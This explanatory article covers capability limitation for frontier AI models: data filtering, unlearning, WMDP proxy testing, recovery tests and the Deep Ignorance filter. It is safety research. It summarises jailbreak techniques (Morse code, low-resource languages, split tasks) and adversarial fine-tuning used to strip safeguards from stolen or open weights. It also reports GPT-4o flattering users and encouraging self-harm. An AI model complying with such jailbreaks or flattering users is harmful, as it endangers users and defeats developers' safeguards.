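# Capability limitation: removing harmful knowledge and abilities from frontier AI models

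## What are capability limitation mitigations, and what are they for?

Capability limitation mitigations change a language model's training, or the finished model, so that it lacks the knowledge or ability to cause serious harm. In ordinary use, a model that doesn't know how to make a biological weapon behaves much like one trained to refuse to explain it. But a determined user can often talk a model out of a refusal, or train the refusal away. If the model lacks the knowledge, the user has to find it elsewhere and supply it to the model.

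The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report by an industry association of leading AI developers, gives the clearest definition of capability limitation mitigations, describing them as methods that "aim to prevent models from possessing knowledge or abilities that could enable harm". They are meant to stop a model from helping a user do something harmful and from pursuing harmful objectives on its own, for example while it runs as an agent with access to other computer systems. The Forum is concerned with three areas of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that improve themselves or do AI research autonomously. It considers the effectiveness of the methods an open research question, and warns that a user can give removed knowledge back to a model at run time.

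Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. Text about pathogens that lets a model help with vaccine development could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen worse. Computer defenders need to know how attackers break in. Developers can therefore rarely separate harmful knowledge cleanly from useful knowledge, which causes most of the difficulties with these methods.

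The Frontier Model Forum lists capability limitation alongside four other kinds of mitigation. Behavioural alignment mitigations train a model to refuse inappropriate requests and to pursue appropriate goals when it acts autonomously. Detection and intervention mitigations monitor a model's inputs and outputs, mostly with automated classifiers, and block or escalate anything that looks dangerous. Access control mitigations control who can use a model and which outside systems it can access. Supporting ecosystem mitigations help people outside the company defend themselves, for instance through shared threat information or better screening of DNA synthesis orders. Developers usually layer several of these, and in 2025 the Forum said that developers relied more on measures that act after deployment than on unlearning or distillation.

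Classifiers and access rules restrict the use of a model's dangerous abilities without changing the model. Refusal training is harder to classify because it does change the model, but it is still a different kind of safeguard from capability limitation. Explaining why requires a rough account of how models acquire knowledge.

### How a model acquires knowledge

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the model does. Nobody sets the weights by hand. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly better.

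Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict text from a huge corpus drawn from across the internet, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Knowing some virology helps it predict the next word of a virology paper, so it learns some virology along the way. In fine-tuning, a much smaller stage that follows, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, or rewards it for answers that people rate highly, until it follows instructions and declines the requests it should decline.

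Models learn most of what they know during pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and adds that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially modify once a model has learned it. A model's knowledge of anthrax, for example, isn't stored as a separate entry that an engineer could find and delete.

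The main methods of capability limitation apply at different stages of a model's development. Data filtering leaves selected material out of the corpus before training. Gradient routing lets each kind of data update only chosen parts of the network during training, so that the developer can later remove the part that holds the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning changes a finished model's weights to remove particular knowledge. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Companies mostly use distillation to copy a strong model's abilities cheaply, but for capability limitation the developer wants an incomplete copy. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks what a weapon-maker would need.

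### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, which might delete abilities that a model already has or might only change when the model uses them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models and artificial tasks so they could know exactly which abilities were present at the start.

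In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often certain letters occur in a string, with far more practice on the letter a than on the letter b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model can get all of these strings right without learning to count b, by counting a as before and adding one. The fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is the string, *f* is the old ability to count a, and *g* is the small new step of adding one. Jain and colleagues call *g* a "wrapper".

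Jain and colleagues found good evidence that fine-tuning had produced such wrappers. When they deleted the right 5 to 15 neurons from a gently fine-tuned model, its performance on the old counting task recovered. A simple linear classifier could also still extract the number of a's from the model's intermediate calculations, although the model no longer reported it. For this reason, they define a model as having an ability if some layer inside it holds the right answer in a form that a simple readout can recover, even if the model doesn't output that answer.

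Jain and colleagues' most relevant experiment used small language models that write children's stories. Some had learned in pretraining to write plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop. A comparison model had never seen a story with a twist. Only one of the three fine-tuning recipes made twists as rare as they were in the comparison model's stories. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists and measured how fast they learned.

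| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then fine-tuned to stop (larger weight changes) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Learned twists, then fine-tuned to stop (smaller weight changes) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

At the start, nobody could have told these models apart by reading their stories. (The 12% for a model that never saw a twist presumably reflects accidental twists or mistakes by the scoring classifier.) A few hundred steps later, the difference was plain. Nearly all of the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, so the individual figures deserve some caution. The measurements of training error are more reliable. For the models with suppressed twists, the error fell within 30 to 300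 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

The experiment also shows that absence is a matter of degree. The model that had never been trained on twists learned to write them too, and had caught up after 3,000 steps. Even complete removal doesn't prevent a model from being taught an ability later. An ability is suppressed if a little further training restores it, and absent to the extent that restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

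Experiments on small models and stories with plot twists give only limited evidence about refusals in a commercial chatbot. Jain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with larger weight changes could disturb the underlying ability more, so their result describes what fine-tuning usually does and does not prove that it can never delete an ability. Still, the behaviour of large models is consistent with their result. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that current safety training changes "surface-level behaviors" but not the underlying capabilities, and that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the wrapper result as a reason to turn to pretraining data. It also reviews earlier attempts to harden models after pretraining, and reports that attackers could consistently undo these defences within several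 hundred steps of fine-tuning.

This distinction now appears in general advice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list data filtering and other interventions during training as promising ways to keep a model from developing abilities such as biothreat knowledge. They warn that methods for erasing a concept from a finished model can fail silently, since some of the ability may remain accessible through certain prompts with no sign that it is there.

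### Where absence would protect and refusal does not

If a person asks a model a dangerous question once and accepts its refusal, the refusal works as well as removing the knowledge would. The case for removal rests on three situations in which someone does more than that.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples that have worked, including requests in Morse code, requests in languages that are scarce in the training data, such as Swahili, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking questions over several conversations. Developers train models to resist each new trick, but attackers find others. One crowdsourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Defences have improved, but according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated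 attackers who had ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. A jailbreak works by getting a model to give information it would otherwise withhold, so if the model lacks that information, the attacker gets only a guess.

Splitting a task into innocent-looking questions is a harder case than the others. Each answer may use ordinary science that no developer would want to remove, so removal helps only if a necessary step requires knowledge the model lacks.

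Theft of the weights is more serious. A company that keeps its weights private can protect the model with input and output filters, user checks and monitoring, but these all run on the company's own computers, so a thief who copies the weights avoids them. Only the safeguards built into the weights remain, and the thief can fine-tune the weights for as long as they like. Fine-tuning would quickly remove refusal training. If the model lacked the harmful knowledge, the thief would at least have to find suitable training material and have the skill to use it.

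In the third situation, the developer chooses to release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Everyone then has the same access as a thief who stole the weights. Open release lets outside researchers study powerful models and spreads control over the technology, benefits that Casper and colleagues stress. But users can also switch off any filter supplied with the model, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

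A developer also cannot take back an open release. In April 2025, OpenAI returned its closed model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found the updated one excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, so a dangerous ability in a closed model today may soon appear in one that anybody can download. It lists training data curation and tamper-resistant unlearning among the research priorities for open-weight models. The case for capability limitation is stronger for these models than in the other two situations, because few of the alternatives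 still work once a model has been downloaded.

### What a method has to do

A method of capability limitation has to meet four demands, and success on one is easy to mistake for success on all of them.

A capability limitation mitigation has to remove the knowledge or ability it targets. For data filtering, engineers measure this as recall, the share of the dangerous material that the filter catches. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that even with high recall, a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless parts, for example by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques. The mitigation works only if the finished model lacks the ability, however thoroughly the developer cleaned the data.

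A mitigation also has to preserve harmless knowledge and abilities. For a filter, precision measures this as the share of discarded material that was actually dangerous. A developer could remove the harmful knowledge by removing biology altogether, but because so much of that knowledge is dual-use, the model would then be of little use to a doctor or a vaccine researcher.

A capability limitation mitigation has to resist attempts to recover the lost ability. The usual test is adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone deliberately trains the model to restore that ability. A method's tamper resistance is the amount of data and computation this takes. Casper and colleagues say that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model. The realistic goal is to make this hard enough that few people who want the ability can manage it.

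The method also has to be affordable. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so even a small percentage increase in training costs is expensive, and a filtering mistake can cost far more than the filter itself. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover poor data curation only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again. Distillation can add costs too, since a developer who wants to serve doctors, programmers and chemists may need to build and maintain a separate limited model for each.

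O'Brien and colleagues designed their data filter to meet all four demands. They wanted a model that lacked a certain body of biological knowledge, kept its unrelated abilities, and resisted adversarial fine-tuning, and they wanted the filtering to use less than 1% of the computation spent on training. They still had to choose between these demands, and accepted the loss of many harmless documents so that the filter would miss fewer dangerous ones.

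## How do researchers test whether a capability is gone?

Researchers who want to show that a model has lost a dangerous ability rarely test that ability itself. A public exam on building biological weapons would help people build them, and US export controls restrict some of the material. AI companies and governments run such tests in private, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that outside researchers can't use private tests to develop better methods. Each private test also covers only a few specific routes to harm, so a model that does poorly on it may still be dangerous in other ways.

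Public research relies on proxies, which are questions or subjects that are safe to publish. Researchers assume that a method that removes a model's knowledge of the proxies would also remove its knowledge of dangerous material.

### WMDP and other stand-ins

The standard proxy is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test by Li and colleagues. The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

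Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would take, and then looked for knowledge close to what the attacker would need. Some questions cover precursors, such as research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which comes before designing new ones. In chemistry, where questions about making or buying substances vary widely in how dangerous they are, the writers stayed near the boundary of the sensitive material. In cybersecurity, they covered components, such as the parts of a cyberweapon that spread and trigger it. Many of the facts have ordinary uses. For example, one biology question is about which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also need to know.

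At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the whole set against export rules. The work cost more than $200,000.

The team also tested whether the proxy tracks more dangerous knowledge. It had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and it gave these to two models before and after unlearning. Both models scored about the same on them as on the public questions. This is decent evidence that WMDP tracks more hazardous facts, but it provides no evidence about practical skill, since the unpublished questions were also multiple-choice and came from the same project.

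WMDP mostly measures factual recall. Some of its biology questions are about troubleshooting experiments, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model could guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work, plan a project or carry out a long series of actions as an agent. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on interpreting images and using software tools, which WMDP doesn't test. Li and colleagues therefore treat a low score as more informative than a high one. A model that lacks the facts probably can't help much, but knowing them may not be enough to produce a working plan.

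Other researchers remove a whole subject as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. Researchers have also used medicine this way. There is plenty of text on these subjects that anyone can publish and study. But success with Lisp is weaker evidence than success with virology, because a programmer can separate Lisp from other code almost perfectly, while nobody can separate weapons biology from vaccine biology that cleanly.

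### Adjusting a score for guessing

A model that knows nothing should get about 25% on a four-option test. To measure how much a filter removed, researchers can therefore compare only the parts of the scores above 25%. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use this formula:

chance-adjusted score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

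A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and a score of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues trained one model on ordinary data and another on data without the text that their filter flagged as harmful. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the model's performance above chance, though its accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

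The one-third figure is the better measure of the filter, because even perfect filtering could have lowered the score by only 8.7 points. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, 33.7% accuracy means that it knew about 12 answers in a hundred, and 30.8% means about 8. This is weak evidence about models that know most of the answers. A fall from 85% to 65% would also be a one-third reduction in accuracy above chance, and the filtered model would still know more than half the answers.

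Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. Chen and colleagues report a margin of error of ±0.4 percentage points for each accuracy. If the two accuracies were at opposite ends of their margins, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

The 25% baseline assumes a model without the relevant knowledge guesses at random, but the options in WMDP often contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. When they gave three large open-weight models the options without the questions, the models still scored between 50% and 55%.

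Other tests have the same flaw. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), researchers scored 51% on a test of questions about images without using the image or the question. Random guessing would score 10%, because each question has ten options.

As a first remedy, O'Brien and colleagues discarded the 405 biology questions that all three models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. They then compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones, one of which had a stronger filter that discarded more documents.

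| Accuracy on WMDP biology | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Shortcuts made every model look more knowledgeable than it was. They also distorted the comparison between the filters. On all the questions, the chance-adjusted reduction is 46% for the stronger filter and 42% for the weaker one. On the 868 remaining questions it is 47% and 51%, which reverses the order. (The two filtered models differ by only about seven questions there, so neither filter is clearly better.)

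Discarding questions this way may remove some good ones. A model that knows virology might recognise the only true statement among four, or work out the missing question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore has models guess the missing question as well as the answer. It counts a correct answer as a shortcut only if the model guesses the question wrong.

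The other remedy was a fill-in version of the test, called a cloze test. The tester attaches each answer to the question separately, so the four options never appear together, and measures the probability the model assigns to each. The most probable answer, after adjusting for length, counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and kept 1,076. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 72% on the original biology questions and 46% on the fill-in version. The fill-in score may understate the model's knowledge, because the harder format probably fails to bring some of it out.

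A filtered model could also do badly because the filter removed exam-like documents and left it with less practice at multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them hardly changed.

A low WMDP score is unlikely to come from refusal training alone. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), researchers gave WMDP questions to two small chat models, with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused when they were given the options, even on questions they usually refused without them.

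### Loss and the compute ratio

Small experimental models often do little better than guessing on hard exams, so a filter can barely lower their scores. Researchers can instead measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word in text it hasn't seen. Any collection of virology papers can serve as the test text, and every word in it provides a measurement.

Raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, because each further improvement takes more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training computation. They train a reference model on all the data and record its loss on each subject about a hundred times along the way. They fit a curve to these points and use it to find when the reference model was as good as the limited model is now:

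compute ratio = (reference training steps needed to match the limited model's loss) / (reference training steps needed to match the reference model's final loss)

Suppose a reference model trains for 100,000 steps. Its loss on virology papers is 2.40 after 40,000 steps and 2.20 at the end. A filtered model finishes training with a loss of 2.40 on the same papers. Its compute ratio for virology is 40,000 / 100,000, or 0.4, so it predicts virology papers as well as the reference model did 40% of the way through training. For subjects that the developer wants to keep, the ratio should be close to 1.

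A ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean that the model kept 40% of its virology. Much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which a filtered model learns from other text. Roland and colleagues looked at individual words in a sentence about herpes and found that removing virology mainly hurt the prediction of specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral", while prediction of common words barely changed. Averaging over the whole text therefore understates how much specialist knowledge the model lost. Predicting the text of a paper is also a different task from troubleshooting an experiment. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks, but concede that it "may not give a complete picture".

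Researchers also can't rank methods by comparing compute ratios from different studies, because each study uses its own reference model. In the example above, suppose another team's reference model had been trained on far more virology and reached a loss of 2.40 after 10,000 of its 100,000 steps. The same filtered model would then have a ratio of 0.1 instead of 0.4. The choice of test papers and the size of the models also affect the ratio. Ratios are useful for comparing methods within one study, where everything else stays the same.

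### Restoring old knowledge or teaching new

A model may have high loss and low exam scores because it lacks knowledge or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by training the model further, as in the plot-twist experiment, but that training also teaches the model new information. If a model passes a virology exam after being fine-tuned on virology papers, the papers may have restored old knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

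Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate these possibilities. They start with facts that are independent of each other, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Knowing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 doesn't help anyone date an unrelated treaty. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts, then split them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V, with 628 and 157 questions respectively in each experiment. They fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. Nothing in T could have taught the model the answers in V, so if it now answers those questions correctly, the information was still in the weights after unlearning.

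They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

The formula doesn't subtract the score a model would get by guessing, so even complete removal wouldn't give a recovery rate of zero. If the original model scored 75% after retraining and the unlearned model could only guess, scoring 25%, the recovery rate would be 33%.

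The test works only if T contains no information that helps with V. Deeb and Roger checked this with a set of randomly generated names and birth years. They took a model that had never seen this data and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

A retraining test can reverse the conclusion drawn from an ordinary exam. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the same design on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. One well-known unlearning method cut a model's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, which looks like nearly complete removal. After retraining on T, the model scored 54.6% on V. After adjusting for chance, the apparent reduction in accuracy shrank from 89% to 9%.

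If retraining on T brings back V, that is strong evidence that the knowledge had survived. Failing to bring it back is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the method may have hidden each fact separately, in a different part of the network. The test also needs facts that don't overlap. Deeb and Roger had to remove questions from WMDP before using it, because some relied on the same information and others tested skills. They say the design doesn't suit an ability such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

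### How the attacker's budget settles the verdict

To measure tamper resistance, testers let the attacker train on the material that the developer removed, because an attacker can benefit whether fine-tuning restores old knowledge or teaches it afresh. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that included papers from which the WMDP team had drawn its biology questions. With enough such training any model will learn, so the result depends on when the tester stops. In the plot-twist experiment, the model that had never seen a twist would have seemed resistant after 30 steps but not after 3,000.

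Published fine-tuning attacks vary widely in the amount of training they use. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed ten earlier studies of attacks aimed at biological knowledge, and the longest attack in each ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps. Their own ran for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer. They say this is meant to represent a limited attacker, and they expect that more training would partly restore the missing abilities even in filtered models. They also used the same amount of attack data for every size of model, although the larger models had trained on far more text. This makes the attack relatively weaker against the larger models, which can make them look more resistant.

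The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights, and kept the best result. When they attacked a model that its developers had hardened against fine-tuning, a wider search raised its accuracy to match the fine-tuned original model. A tester who tries only one poor setting may credit the defence when the attack was weak. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attacks show only the minimum a capable attacker could achieve.

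Even their 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and that a lack of good training material is more likely to hold an attacker back. WMDP and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and a collection of actually dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the amount of specialist text used in a recovery test indicates real-world protection better than the number of steps does.

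## How is dangerous material filtered out of training data, and how well does that work?

Data filtering is the most direct method of capability limitation. A training corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far more than people could read, so software has to choose which ones to leave out. How well filtering works depends on how well the software chooses and how much a model can still learn about dangerous subjects from the remaining text.

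By the summer of 2025, several AI companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged whether the filtering had worked. Their study, Deep Ignorance, gives those details for its own filtering. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

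### The Deep Ignorance filter

The filter targeted the kind of biology that WMDP tests. The WMDP team had collected 24,453 scientific papers related to that knowledge, including those used to write the exam questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used the first set as examples of what to remove and the second as examples of what to keep.

The first stage is a blocklist of keywords. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the target papers and extracted technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, then kept only those it judged relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, some as specific as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) and others as broad as "bioinformatics". Documents that contain two or more of these terms go on to the second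 stage, and the rest stay in the corpus. The keyword search takes very little computing power and cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents.

A blocklist can't distinguish a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals from a news story that mentions two of the same terms. The second stage therefore uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier to score how likely a document is to contain the target material. It reads long documents in pieces, and if any piece scores above a threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

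O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might miss the same facts in a lecture transcript or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, so that the training data would include the kind of text the classifier would later have to classify.

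They applied the filter to two sets of training data. The first was 500 billion tokens of English web text, about 410 million documents. The second was for annealing, a shorter final stage of pretraining on better and more specialised text. It had 50 billion tokens, half from the web and half from scholarly papers, Wikipedia and practice tasks. The two main versions of the filter differed only in this final stage:

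- The strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.
- The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but let the classifier review the flagged annealing documents. It removed 4.96% of them overall.

Even the weak filter kept a document only if it looked almost certainly harmless. Its classifier gives scores between 0 and 1, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.0105. When the threshold was 0.5 and the classifier reviewed both datasets, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

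Filtering added little computation. The most demanding version, which ran the classifier on both sets of data, took 0.83% as many operations as training the model, and half of those went into rewriting papers for the classifier to learn from. The weak filter took 0.61%. Filtering took a larger share of machine time, presumably because the chips spent much of the run waiting. The full filtering run occupied 80 high-end chips for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 chip-hours, nearly a fifth of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. A developer can reuse a filtered corpus for several models, though, and filtering it takes the same amount of computation however large the models are.

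### False positives and false negatives

A filter can remove a harmless document, which is a false positive, or leave in a dangerous one, which is a false negative. False positives lower the filter's precision, and false negatives lower its recall.

Take a corpus of a million documents, and suppose that 5,000 of them contain material the developer wants to remove. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests the blocklist had a recall of 98%, so it would catch 4,900 of them. It flagged 8.42% of the real pretraining documents, which would be 84,200 here. The other 79,300 flagged documents would be harmless. Now suppose that a classifier reviews everything the blocklist flagged, recognises 90% of the dangerous documents, and wrongly condemns 5% of the harmless ones. (The 5,000 and the classifier's two error rates are invented for the example.)

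| In a corpus of a million documents | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents removed | 4,900 | 4,410 |
| Dangerous documents left in (false negatives) | 100 | 590 |
| Harmless documents removed (false positives) | 79,300 | 3,965 |
| Recall | 98% | 88% |
| Precision | 6% | 53% |

The classifier keeps about 75,000 more harmless documents but also lets through 490 more dangerous ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a model learns from the extra dangerous documents and how much it would lose without the harmless ones.

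The example also shows why a filter's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision on a real corpus. The blocklist had a precision of 58% on one of O'Brien and colleagues' test sets and 44% on another that included web documents. More than a third of the documents in the second set were on the target subject, compared with one in two hundred in the example. When dangerous documents are so rare, even a low error rate on harmless ones produces far more false positives than correct removals. Overall accuracy is even less informative, since a filter that removed nothing from the example corpus would classify 99.5% of the documents correctly.

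O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure precision or recall on the real corpus, because that would have required labeling a large part of it by hand. They looked at a small random sample of what the weak filter had removed from the annealing data. Some of it was biomedical research, including a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B. Other removals were plain mistakes, including a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The filter also discarded some French translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier had learned only from English text. In a multilingual corpus, English keywords would probably also miss dangerous text in other languages.

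### Replacing what the filter removes

If a developer removes a tenth of the corpus without replacing it, the filtered model trains on less text than the unfiltered one. It may then do worse on everything, and nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the missing subject. Both main studies avoided this by training their filtered and unfiltered models on equal amounts of data. Chen and colleagues, in Anthropic's study, started from a larger pool of documents, so that enough remained after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a small part of the corpus when training their filtered models.

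The subject of the replacement text matters too. A filter for dangerous biology mostly removes biology, including much that is harmless. If the developer fills the gap with random web pages, the model trains on about as much text as before but much less science, and could lose knowledge of ordinary biology that the developer didn't mean to remove. The strong filter discarded about 8.3 million annealing documents, most of them scholarly papers or web pages. The annealing data had 31 million scholarly papers, so the filter could have removed as many as a quarter of them.

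For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues therefore replaced the discarded annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These share some vocabulary with the dangerous documents, so they probably cover related subjects, and the replacements kept the share of scientific text about the same. The model trained this way scored 44.8% on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model and 43.2% for the strongly filtered one. The weak filter also removed fewer documents than the strong one, so comparing the two filtered models can't isolate the effect of replacement.

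O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the target papers with wrong facts, then mixed these versions into the annealing data. They expected this to make the real knowledge harder to restore, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. If so, it matters that replacement text comes from neighbouring subjects and doesn't discuss the dangerous one at all.

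### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of data. The models differed only in the filtering of that data, so differences in their scores should come from the filter or from chance. The table gives their accuracy on the two stricter versions of WMDP's biology test, where guessing would score 25%, and on four tests of general ability. (The paper reports the scores on the 868 questions twice, with differences of up to 0.7 points, so they don't exactly match those in the previous section.)

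| Accuracy | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Classifier used in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, 868 questions without shortcuts | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| WMDP biology, fill-in version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% | 51.8% |
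| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 55.4% |

All three filtered models score close to chance on the fill-in test, but they keep roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions. One reason may be that a model with some general biology can rule out wrong options when it sees all four. O'Brien and colleagues also tried an attack that adjusts a model's internal activity using 32 practice questions, which are far too few to teach it much biology. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed on the fill-in test, and they suspect it taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The fill-in result is therefore better evidence that the facts are missing, though the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on that test, so filtering had little room to lower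 the score.

For the model in the last column, the classifier reviewed every document that the blocklist flagged, in both pretraining and annealing, and returned some of them to the corpus. The model still knew about as little of the target subject as the others, so many of the documents that the blocklist removed when used alone probably didn't need to be removed.

The general tests show little damage. Removing virology probably didn't cause the seven-point gain on LAMBADA, since the paper gives the unfiltered model's score as 47% in one table and 52% in another. Differences of a point or two on any of these tests probably mean nothing. O'Brien and colleagues concluded from these results that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

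That conclusion holds for subjects far from the filtered material, but it is weaker for the people who would miss the removed text most. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions and found that filtering had only a minor effect. They left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap with what WMDP tests. A filtered model might still help a student with cell biology but be much less useful to a virologist.

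### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues faced a broader task, since Anthropic wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They compared six ways to recognise it:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions to flag whatever violated a written description of harmful content, which Anthropic calls a constitution
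- the same large model with a constitution that stressed a different aspect of the subject
- a comparison of two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better than the ordinary one does
- a very cheap classifier that looks only at which words and pairs of words a document contains
- a search for names from a list of dangerous items, scored by how densely they occur.

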